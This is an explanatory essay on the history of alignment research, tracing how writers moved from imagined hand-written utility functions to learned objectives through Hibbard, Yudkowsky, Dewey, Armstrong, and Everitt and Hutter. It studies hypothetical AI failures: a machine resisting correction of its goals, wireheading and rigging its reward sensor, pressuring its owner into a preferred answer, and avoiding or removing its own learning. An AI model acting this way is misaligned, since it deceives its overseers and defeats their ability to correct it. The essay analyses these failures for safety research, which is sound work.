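# How alignment researchers came to expect learned rather than hand-written AI objectives

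## What it means to give an AI system an objective

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Much of the work concerns a system's objective, which is whatever people build or train the system to achieve. Some objectives are hand-written, meaning people state them in a formula or a program. Others are learned, meaning the system or its training process infers them from data about people, such as what they do, what they choose or how they judge a result.

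Between about 2000 and 2012, writers who worried about very advanced AI usually described a machine that maximizes a formula supplied by its programmers. By 2018, alignment researchers mostly expected the objective to be learned from people's behaviour and judgments. Many of the early writers described the formula in order to reject it, so it is not quite right that researchers tried to write human values down, failed, and then turned to machine learning.

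### Utility, reward and policy

Take a robot that cleans a flat while the owner is at work. One way to give it an objective is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher meaning better. Suppose the programmer writes a very short one: a clean floor at six o'clock is worth 10 and a dirty floor is worth 0. If the robot starts now, on a half-empty battery, it has a 60% chance of finishing. If it charges first, the chance is 90%. An expected-utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the largest sum:

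EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and the sum runs over the outcomes o. The sum is 6 for starting now and 9 for charging first, so the robot charges first.

Nobody gave the robot a value for charging, so charging gets its value from the clean floor it leads to. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length design for a benevolent AI, called an intermediate aim like charging a subgoal and an aim with value of its own, like the clean floor, a supergoal. It calculated a subgoal's value as in the robot example, by multiplying probability by value. For example, an event with an 83% chance of bringing about something worth 14.81 has a derived value of 12.29.

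Suppose the flat also contains a vase. The programmer never mentioned vases in the objective, so breaking one doesn't lower the robot's score. If a route that knocks the vase over raises the chance of finishing to 95%, its expected score is 9.5 and the robot takes it. Most of the early worry about utility functions was that an AI would do this kind of damage on a larger scale, to things its objective left out.

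*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same procedure but points out that it does not specify which actions count as available, or what "would happen" if the agent took an action that it is not in fact going to take.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, uses a reward function instead. A reward function scores behaviour during training or operation, usually step by step. The cleaning robot might get one point for every minute its camera shows no dirt. Training then adjusts the robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next movement, to collect more points. De Font Reaulx defines the ideal case as one in which the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of its rewards, where "discounted" means that later points count for less.

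A reward function and a utility function can give different scores to the same behavior. A robot that turns its camera to a blank wall earns full reward, but the utility function gives the afternoon a 0 because the floor is dirty.

### The machine the early writers had in mind

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) are unusually clear about which kind of function they mean. They start from the worry that a self-improving AI could grow too powerful for anyone to stop, and consider a proposal to program its goal system "to want what we want" before that point. In a footnote, they explain that they mean a future design with a utility function over states of affairs, not the reinforcement learners of their day, whose only goal was to maximize expected reward. They write that a reinforcement learner might hijack its own reward function, as the robot does with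 its camera (this is usually called "wireheading"). It might also never become superintelligent, since it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

The machine in these arguments did not exist, and the people arguing about it knew that. Nobody in 2012 could have run an experiment on one, so they reasoned from a definition. Muehlhauser and Helm define intelligence as optimal fulfilment of goals across a wide variety of environments, and they call this "optimization power". On that definition, you can't infer a machine's goal from how capable it is. For example, a very capable machine could have the goal of making paperclips, in which case it would make a great many of them.

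Yudkowsky uses a small calculation to show why the goal had to be right before the machine became powerful. An AI is certain of three supergoals, and its programmers decide to delete one. If the AI blocks the change, its future self will work toward all three, but if it permits the change, its future self will work toward only two. Blocking the change scores higher by the AI's current goals, so it blocks the programmers. Yudkowsky admits exceptions, such as a machine whose programmers will destroy it unless it changes, but generally an AI with a mistaken goal will resist having it corrected. This result assumes that the machine judges a proposed new goal by its old ones and that it treats the old ones as certain. Yudkowsky responded by dropping the second assumption.

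The formal model behind much of this work is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by considering every computable explanation of the data and giving simpler ones more weight. Sequential decision theory finds the actions with the highest expected reward once the probabilities are known. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but acknowledged that no computer can run it.

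AIXI takes its reward as an input, and the model doesn't cover where that reward comes from or whether it tracks anything a person wants. AIXI is also a reward maximizer, which Muehlhauser and Helm said they were not talking about. Soares and Fallenstein explain that reward maximizers are a concern because an agent that excels at making its observations score well is likely to find clever ways to seize control of those observations. Writers on alignment therefore tended to keep the ideal maximizer and replace what it maximizes. According to an account on LessWrong, Daniel Dewey's 2011 value learner is a maximizer comparable to AIXI that works from a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability.

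### Did anyone plan to write the values by hand?

Muehlhauser and Helm cite machine ethicists who had proposed rule-following machines, including a Kantian one. They also quote a warning from that literature that programming a machine leaves no room for vagueness.

Such a plan is much harder to find among the writers who worried about superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm use the hand-written goal as a thought experiment, in which an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and then enforce, exactly and forever, whatever moral theory it is given. If the theory is that only pleasure counts, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each in an endless loop of one pleasant experience. If the goal is to minimize suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If the goal is to satisfy human desires, the genie finds that desires conflict, both between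 people and within one person, and that it is easier to rewire everybody to be content with lying on the ground. Adding rules doesn't solve the problem, because the machine would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle to get around, and a rule within its goals would need definitions of "harm" and "human" that nobody has.

In this argument, a hand-written utility function is a way to test a moral theory by looking at what results from it. Muehlhauser and Helm invite readers to test their own favourite theories this way. They want to support the complexity of value thesis, the claim that no short, simple rule yields what humans value.

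They call the test's cases intuition pumps and say plainly that they cannot show every theory would fail. Their evidence from psychology is better. In one experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. People who know their own preferences this badly are unlikely to write them accurately in code. The result is an equal problem for any method that learns values by asking people about them.

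Muehlhauser and Helm distrusted learning too. They discuss proposals to let a machine learn ethical principles from particular cases, and answer with an anecdote about an army neural network that was trained to spot tanks in a forest but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. They conclude from this that a goal system must be explicit to be safe. They recommend deriving its content from people rather than writing it by hand, through value extrapolation, which means working out what people would value if they knew more and had reflected further. They hoped that neuroscientists might find something like a hidden utility function in the part of the brain that handles deliberate choice.

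Yudkowsky had already gone further in 2001, writing that the field does not consist of drawing up "endless lists of proscriptions" for AIs to follow. In his design, the AI treats a supergoal as a hypothesis about what is friendly, and what the programmers say as evidence about it. In one example, an action is friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. The programmer says so in 72,000 of those, says nothing in about 18,000, and objects by mistake in 9. In the other 10,000, the action is unfriendly and the programmer very probably objects. So if the programmer objects, the action is far more likely to be unfriendly than friendly, and the AI should reconsider. Yudkowsky also warned that unless the designer is very careful, the signal that adjusts the probabilities becomes the real goal, and the AI again has a fixed objective, such as one about what the programmers type.

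Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky assumed that people would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to make such inferences, and he called doing it by ordinary programming "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

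The best-known description of a programmer writing a utility function comes from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). The programmer wants the AI to promote happiness, but no programming language has a term for happiness. Defining it through other human concepts does not help, because the definition must eventually be written in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. In the book, the passage introduces a survey of alternatives, though read alone it looks like a plan to hand-code values that has run into a problem. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists hand-coding as only one of several ways to give an AI its values, alongside artificial evolution, reinforcement learning, imitating how humans acquire values, and starting with temporary values to replace later.

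Ernest Davis, whose criticism the guide reprints, thought the picture of the programmer misleading all the same. Bostrom takes for granted that AI researchers will solve computer vision and then treats ethics as though someone had to build it out of registers. A machine good enough to manipulate people, Davis argued, would already have to understand their morality, and he could not see what would then be hard about getting it to follow that morality. He suggested telling the AI to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. (They are dead so that the AI cannot change their minds. A commenter replied that it could rewrite the books about them.)

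Soares and Fallenstein give the usual reason for doubting Davis's last step. Humans have learned what natural selection "intended" sex for, but they still use contraceptives. Understanding where a goal came from does not make anyone adopt it, so builders must deliberately construct a system that pursues the intended goal. That seems right, but it leaves open how hard this is once a machine already has the relevant concepts, and in 2014 nobody had such a machine to test.

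Soares and Fallenstein call it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. They compare the problem to recognizing cats. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but a program can learn to do it from examples, and perhaps a program could learn human intentions in a similar way. They think this approach would still be difficult. Training on examples that label happy people "good" might produce a machine that builds simple animatronic figures with happy faces, and covering every relevant aspect of human value with examples is hard for the same reason that writing it down is hard.

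The idea of having a machine learn ethics dates back to at least 1982. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the statistician I. J. Good, who that year imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it form a general theory.

The hand-written utility function, then, was more often a form that writers assumed than one they proposed. This evidence comes from a small circle, since apart from Bostrom's book and Davis's reply, the texts on superintelligence here come from one non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Writers in that circle stopped expecting programmers to write the function's content quite early, but they kept the idea of a machine that maximizes a function ranking outcomes. When they turned to learning, they mostly pictured a system that first learns its objective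 and then optimizes it.

### The cases to come

Even when an AI system learns its objective, someone still decides by hand what counts as evidence of what people want. That evidence is usually a proxy, which matches what people want only in some situations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore describes human ratings as an indirect metric for the target reward.

| Date | Case | What the system learns | What people still write by hand |
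|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A proposal to learn human happiness | How to recognize happiness in people | The decision that happiness is the thing to maximize |
| 2011 | Dewey's value learner | Which candidate utility functions are probable | The pool of candidates and the rule for what counts as evidence |
| 2000 to 2016 | Inverse reinforcement learning | A reward function that would explain a person's behaviour | An assumption linking behaviour to reward, for example that the person maximizes it |
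| 2016 | Two research agendas for machine learning | Parts of the objective, from limited human input (as open problems) | The rest of the objective, with safeguards against errors in it |
| 2017 | An experiment with human comparisons | A reward model: a neural network that predicts which behaviour people judge better | The question people answer and the training procedure |
| 2018 | The reward modeling agenda | A reward model for harder tasks, from users' feedback | The split between a reward model and a policy that maximizes its score |
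| Early 2020s | Language models | Patterns in human text, including how people talk about values; later, raters' preferences | The text-prediction objective, the choice of text and the instructions to raters |
| Mid-2020s | Verifiable rewards | A policy only | The objective itself: a program that checks the final answer or runs tests |

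## A 2001 proposal to learn human happiness, and the argument from complexity

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal for a powerful AI with a learned objective. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began by rejecting rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that laws are ambiguous, so somebody has to judge how they apply, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes. He compared controlling an AI with laws to building intelligence out of hand-written rules, which he thought had already failed.

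His alternative would let programmers make human happiness a machine's goal without having to define it. They would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recognizer into a much more capable machine as its source of reward, so that the machine did more of whatever made people happy. The machine could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as reward.

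Hibbard saw some of the danger himself. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine can raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted the machine to resemble a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. But a reward is also a single number, and the column doesn't explain how to turn those values into one.

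### Tiny smiling faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the recognizer would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If so, he wrote, a superintelligent machine might cover the galaxy in molecule-sized smiley faces.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this absurd. He argued that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley from a human face, and that Yudkowsky was imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference. In a passage that Yudkowsky later quoted, Hibbard added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any living person.

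Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is much easier than classifying them. Two images are different if any pixel differs, but whether a new image counts as a smile depends on which concept the machine has learned, and the training examples don't determine which one it learns. Suppose three smiles are labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. A concept that counts a molecular smiley as a smile can fit all these labels, and so can one that doesn't.

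Yudkowsky illustrated how many such concepts there are. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labels is consistent with an enormous number of these. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize one way rather than another, determines which one it learns, and that may not be the one the designer intended. This shows that labels alone don't determine which concept is learned, but not how often a real learning method would learn the wrong one.

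Shane Legg, who had worked with Hutter on a formal measure of intelligence, objected in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He thought intelligence requires deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not mistake smiling faces for happy people. It might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but not by accident.

Legg seems right about this, but his point doesn't fix the problem with the 2001 design, in which engineers train the recognizer first and then freeze it. The superintelligence could know that a plastic figure isn't happy and still receive reward for making one. Hibbard's point about a superhuman recognizer is the better defence because it concerns the component that produces the reward. But a recognizer can read human faces better than any human and still be untested on objects that nobody has imagined yet.

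Yudkowsky also argued that the design would fail even if the recognizer picked out exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. The machine would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing people would be the only way it could get smiles. Once it was strong enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. By the time Yudkowsky made this argument, Hibbard had revised the design so that people's expressed agreement would train the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "yes, that's happiness".

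One commenter agreed with Yudkowsky's general point but thought the smileys were among the stupidest examples he could have chosen. The commenter's alternative was an AI that puts a drug in the water supply and makes everyone profoundly content.

### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard eventually conceded a point close to the drug example. By 2008 he had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", which the AI would again learn to recognize. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged that such an AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face claim was wrong, and called it moot.

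In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argued that Hibbard's machine would build huge numbers of animatronics to trigger the recognizer, and added in a footnote that Hibbard had since acknowledged "this flaw". But in his note, Hibbard conceded a different flaw, that the machine could modify people so that they were satisfied. The recognizer is wrong about the animatronics, which better training data might fix, but it is right that the modified people are satisfied, so making it more accurate would not help.

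Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, proposed a replacement the same year. One system would only observe people and build a model of the world, including a model of each person's values. Hibbard's analogy was translation software, which had improved when programs learned from large samples of real language instead of linguists' rules. A second system would then act. To judge a possible future, it would let a model of each person, as that person is now, explore the future and rate it from 0 to 1:

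U(future) = average over all people d of f(rating of that future by d as d is now)

Present-day people rate that future, so the AI gains nothing by changing them. If each person's future self supplied the rating instead, the AI could raise its score by changing that person. The list of people is also fixed, so the AI has no incentive to create new people who are easy to please. The function f rises steeply at low ratings and flattens at high ones, so the AI gains most by helping whoever is worst off, much like the mother in the 2001 column.

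Hibbard said he could not prove the design free of unintended behaviour. He was also unsure how to handle people whose values change later. An AI that never updates would serve values that people no longer hold, but he also saw risks in letting its utility function evolve. The design is still a utility maximizer, but Hibbard changed where the utilities come from.

### Complex and fragile

Yudkowsky's objections draw on two theses about human values. One, the complexity thesis, is that any program that ranked outcomes the way people do would have to be long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having for their own sake. It claims that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python, but grants that nobody can establish this definitively without first settling what makes a value judgment correct.

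*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the argument from complexity with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which makes futures more or less probable according to a function the user sets. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so he favours futures in which she is far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her out. The device also has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative score, but a flaming beam kills him before he can reach it.

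The pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anyone. It carries out a function that omits things any human rescuer would take for granted. The thesis is therefore about how much an objective must include. A machine's ability to predict what people want is a separate issue, which came up again in the dispute over GPT-4.

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues for the stronger fragility thesis, that a future that doesn't inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds one highly optimized experience and replays it forever. Another mind values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind is possible. He claimed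 that there is more than one value whose omission would make the future nearly worthless, but not that this is true of every value.

These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky doesn't try to give the full argument in the essay. He says that defending the thesis relies on 75% of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Soares defines the thesis more carefully, but he says that arguing for it is beyond the scope of his paper and assumes it is true.

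### Why the highest score tends to be extreme

Soares describes how a small omission could do great damage. In Hibbard's case, he considers three quantities: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. Size and moral worth have hardly varied in nearly all human experience, because the things that looked happy were people, roughly two metres tall. Hibbard's objective includes only the count. The highest counts come from very small objects, and the smallest objects that can look happy have little moral worth.

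Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 units of material. A person takes 100 units to make, smiles once and has a value of 1. A tiny smiling figure takes 1 unit to make, also counts as one smile and has a value of 0.

| Use of the material | Smiles | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 10 | 10 |
| 9 people and 100 figures | 109 | 9 |
| 5 people and 500 figures | 505 | 5 |
| 1,000 figures | 1,000 | 0 |

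Replacing a person adds 99 smiles and removes 1 unit of value, so a machine that maximizes smiles will replace everyone. A recognizer trained and tested only on people could have made no errors before the replacements began, because every smile in its data belonged to a person.

Soares points to linear programming, where a theorem guarantees that a maximum lies at a corner of the space of options, as it does here. He extends this to other problems only "for intuitively similar reasons". He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values.

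Soares argues that patching the objective fails because each patch rules out one method while the machine still maximizes the same count of smiles, so it turns to the easiest method left. If the designers require the smiles to come from real humans, the machine drugs people. If they also forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of people's brains directly.

### Does complexity make value fragile?

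Fragility doesn't follow from complexity alone. A street map of a large city contains a lot of information, but it is still useful with an alley missing. Fragility also requires an error that makes something worthless score higher than something valuable, and a machine that can exploit that error.

In the example above, a small error in the recognizer can be harmless or can eliminate everyone, depending on whether it scores each figure below or above 0.01, where a figure scores as well as a person for the same material. Suppose it gives each figure a score of 0.005 instead of 1. This is still a mistake, but 1,000 figures now score 5 and 10 people score 10, so the machine keeps the people and no value is lost. At 0.02, the figures score 20, and the machine replaces all the people with figures.

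The shape of the objective matters too. If n figures together score 0.2 × √n, so that each extra figure adds less than the one before, the highest-scoring plan is 9 people and 100 figures, with a score of 11 and a value of 9. The machine's reach also matters, because if it can only rearrange 100 of the 1,000 units, the original smile-counting objective leads to the loss of one person rather than ten. Fragility is much easier to believe for a machine that maximizes without limit and controls nearly everything, which is the machine Yudkowsky had in mind. Soares mentions "limited optimization", in which a system doesn't pursue its objective as hard, as a promising idea but sets it aside.

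*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong post, accepts that human values are complex but argues that they could still lead to a simple future. For example, one value might outweigh all the others once a machine can satisfy it on a vast scale. If so, a universe filled with copies of one thing wouldn't prove that somebody had left out part of human value.

*No Easy Eutopia*, from the research organization Forethought, is more sympathetic to fragility, though its claim is weaker. It argues that a near-best future, or "eutopia", is not an easy target. Forethought measures the value of futures by comparing gambles. If eutopia is hard to reach, a 60% chance of it with a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that most people would find wonderful. Forethought admits that this result is not intuitively obvious. On that scale, those futures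 are worth less than 60% of the best one. That would be an enormous loss, but still far from Yudkowsky's "almost nothing".

### Learning, or a procedure for working out what people want

The complexity of human values is an obvious reason to learn them from people, but it also makes the learning less reliable. LessWrong's page on *complexity of value* contrasts learning values with learning facts. A system that correctly answers many different factual problems probably has a general method that will also work on unfamiliar ones. But if values have no simple core to learn, a system trained to act well on problems A, B and C may act badly on a very different problem D.

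Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a national dispute. A machine could not learn whether to switch off her life support from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, because nobody labelling them would have had to think about the question. Soares worries about considerations so obvious to humans that nobody puts them in the data, such as whether a happy-looking thing has a brain. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve either problem.

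In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky concluded that a solution had to go beyond both human-labelled examples and human-written definitions. He had already proposed one in 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Programmers would specify a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and the AI would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Such an AI could give Fred the box with the diamond without having diamonds on a list of values.

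This is a clever way around the length problem, because the programmers only have to specify how to get the long description out of people's heads. But the procedure is still hand-written. Somebody has to decide what "knew more" means and in what order people learn things, and different choices could produce different wishes. Yudkowsky recognized that an extrapolation might be unpredictable, contradict itself, or produce a result the original person would barely recognize. If value is fragile, a small mistake in the procedure could do as much harm as leaving an item off a list of values.

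Hibbard's 2012 design extrapolates much less. It shows the future in question to a model of each person, which would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes, but then rates that future by the values the person already holds. Using people's present values leaves fewer choices to the programmers but keeps whatever is wrong with those values.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) recommended that an AI learn and inherit human values in detail, and use them as the basis for further "normalization and reflection".

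## Daniel Dewey's 2011 value learner and the formal models that followed

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) described an agent that keeps learning its objective while it acts, whereas Hibbard's 2001 design trained a recognizer and then froze it. Dewey's agent starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and uses its experience to work out which of them is probably right. Dewey reached this design in three steps, each changing one term in the previous formula.

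### Three agents

All three agents maximize expected value, as the cleaning robot did, but they differ in what they count as value. In the formulas below, e is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and a is an action it could take now, at step k. A history h is a complete record of actions and observations up to some final step m. P(h | e, a) is the probability of history h if the agent takes a after e. In each formula, the outer sum runs over the possible histories.

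The reward maximizer adds up rewards:

V(a) = Σ P(h | e, a) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

Here rₖ to rₘ are the rewards the agent receives in h from now until the end. AIXI works this way. Dewey rejected this approach because reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and people don't have that goal. Engineers can try to make reward depend on good work, but this only changes how the agent gets reward, not its goal. If it finds an easier source of reward, it will use that instead.

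The second agent maximizes a fixed utility function over histories:

V(a) = Σ P(h | e, a) × U(h)

The utility function U(h) assigns a score to the agent's whole history h, so a history in which the agent tampers with its reward sensor can get a low score. But someone has to write U before switching the agent on.

The value learner replaces U with a weighted average over the pool:

V(a) = Σ P(h | e, a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

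The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything in h. The agent scores each possible future with every candidate and weights each score by how probable that candidate would be at the end of that future. Because the agent uses P(U | h) rather than P(U | e), it judges a future by what it would know by then, which gives it a reason to gather information.

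The part in square brackets assigns one number to each history, as a utility function does, so the value learner is formally a case of the second agent with a very complicated U.

In April 2011, Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of Dewey's draft to an online discussion group, where Curt Welch complained that Dewey had written a paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning. The published abstract mentions reinforcement learning as the approach to avoid. A 2016 proof showed that Welch's complaint had more merit than it seems to have.

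### Tea or coffee

Suppose a household robot has to bring its owner a drink and assigns equal probability to two candidate utility functions. If the owner wants tea, tea is worth 0.5 and coffee 0. If the owner wants coffee, coffee is worth 1 and tea 0.

Serving coffee without asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the robot asks first and the owner answers honestly, it always brings the right drink, and the expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. So the robot asks first, without anyone having to program it to seek information.

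Suppose the robot can also pressure the owner into answering "coffee", and it knows that this always works. The plan's value depends on P(U | h), where the history h includes an answer given under pressure.

| Plan | Value if a pressured answer counts as evidence | Value if it is discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Serve coffee unasked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then serve | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Extract "coffee", then serve coffee | 1.0 | 0.5 |

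If the answer counts as evidence, the robot extracts it, because the robot then becomes certain that the owner wants coffee and scores the future accordingly. Otherwise, the odds stay at 50–50 and the robot asks politely.

In a footnote, Dewey says that an agent can't steer its own beliefs about U in this way, provided its probabilities are well behaved. The reason is a basic property of Bayesian reasoning. Before an agent looks at some evidence, the average of the beliefs it might end up with has to equal the belief it has now:

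Σ P(h | e, a) × P(U | h) = P(U | e), for every action a

Asking politely passes this test because the robot's confidence in coffee goes to 1 half the time and to 0 half the time, so the average is still 0.5. Extracting the answer "coffee" fails when that answer counts, because the robot's confidence goes to 1 every time.

The footnote is correct about an agent whose predictions and evidence rule come from one consistent set of probabilities. Such an agent could be wrong about its owner, but it couldn't expect to gain from rigging the answer. However, the value learner's formula doesn't guarantee that consistency. P(h | e, a) is a prediction about the world that improves as the agent learns how people behave, while P(U | h) comes from the designer. If the designer assumed that people always say what they want, and the robot later discovers that they say "coffee" when pressed, the two probabilities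 no longer match and the robot can exploit the difference.

Dewey writes in his abstract that value learners can learn any utility function as long as people tell them "what constitutes evidence about that utility function". In the tea example, this rule for evidence determines whether the robot asks its owner or bullies him. The designer no longer has to write down what people want, but still has to write the rule for evidence by hand, and a mistake in it can do as much damage as a mistake in the utility function.

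### Agents that would rather not know

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) examined how a learner's present values can interfere with its learning. His example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 each to baking cakes and killing people being the right thing to do. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right.

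Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its current, divided values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it currently values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it currently values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing the three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Judged by the values it would hold after the answer, asking would be worth 2, the average of 1 and 3. Armstrong warned that the mistake is easy to make without noticing, because the two formulas look almost the same. He also thought that Dewey's paper mixed them when the agent couldn't observe which of several worlds it was in.

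Soares described a similar failure as one of three open problems for value learning. It is Yudkowsky's point about an AI that protects a mistaken goal, applied to a system that is still learning. If the system rates a world full of happy-looking animatronics highly, and predicts that more training data would lower that rating, it may remove its own learning mechanism. Programmers could try to protect the mechanism's code, but Soares doubted this would work against a system able to model itself. He wanted a system that would rate removing the mechanism poorly even when it could do so, and in 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for one.

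Using later values doesn't solve everything either. Suppose Armstrong's agent knows that if it asks, the programmers will say "cake". Asking is worth 1, because it will then bake one cake. Not asking is worth 1.5, because its values formally stay at 50–50 until somebody answers. So the agent avoids asking, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability. If cakes were the easier option, the agent would instead try hard to get someone to say "cake".

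Armstrong proposed requiring the averaging property from the tea example, which he called "conservation of expected ethics", and then showed that it isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy thing, which has a 50% chance of being right, for an expected value of 1.5. Then a reliable source offers to tell it that the right option is the hard one. It would then make one of the right thing, for a value of 1. The probability of "cake" averages 0.5 with or without the information, so the agent satisfies the condition, but it still prefers not to be told. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it also has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He admitted he didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger condition, and that it might be too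 strong to be useful.

He also offered a cruder design that compensates the agent for changing its utility function. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 if it keeps its present utility function u, and 3 if it switches to a new one, v. It receives a one-time correction of 10 − 3 = 7 when it switches, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to block or hurry the change. It acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v afterwards.

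This agent would sacrifice anything it will value tomorrow for a tiny gain by its current values, and it has no particular reason to look after the machinery that updates it. Armstrong said that getting the agent to arrive at values that are good for people was the much bigger part of the problem and was still unsolved.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) built the averaging idea into an agent that learns from rewards. The agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. If a chess position brings a reward of 1, the agent rules out every candidate utility function that gives that position a different value.

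Everitt and Hutter proved that this achieves nothing on its own, because without further restriction such an agent gives every action the same value as a plain reward maximizer would. Welch therefore had a point, since a value learner that takes its reward signal at face value is the reward maximizer that Dewey had rejected.

In their example, an agent can lose a chess game or reach a neutral result worth 0. It considers two candidate utility functions, one with probability 2/3 that values losing at −1 and one with probability 1/3 that values losing at +1. The agent should therefore avoid losing. But if it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the second candidate fits the reading. The agent then becomes certain that it was supposed to lose, which makes the plan worth 1.

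To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter gave the agent two sets of probabilities. One predicts the reading it will receive, and a rigged sensor is certain to read 1. The other gives the probability of that reading if the sensor accurately reflected the true utility, which after a loss is only 1/3. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state the action could lead to, so it can't rig the sensor to read 1. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result. The household robot would fail the same check, since it expects pressure to produce "coffee" every time but thinks it only 50% likely that the owner wants coffee.

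The best feature of this proposal is that the designer doesn't have to list the ways an agent could cheat. Everitt and Hutter tested it in a toy world with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions. The plain reward maximizer always chose a state with its sensor stuck at the highest reading. Under most settings, the restricted agent was allowed to choose only states where the sensor worked properly.

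The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two sets of probabilities agree whenever the sensor is working, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee that in general. In the experiment, they guaranteed it by giving the agent two states in which they knew the sensor was working. According to their comparison of designs, the designer of an ordinary value learner has to specify the rule for evidence, while the designer of their agent has to specify the starting probabilities over utility functions. They expected inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour, to have the same weakness as reward, because an agent can tamper with any signal it learns from.

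### Rigged learning

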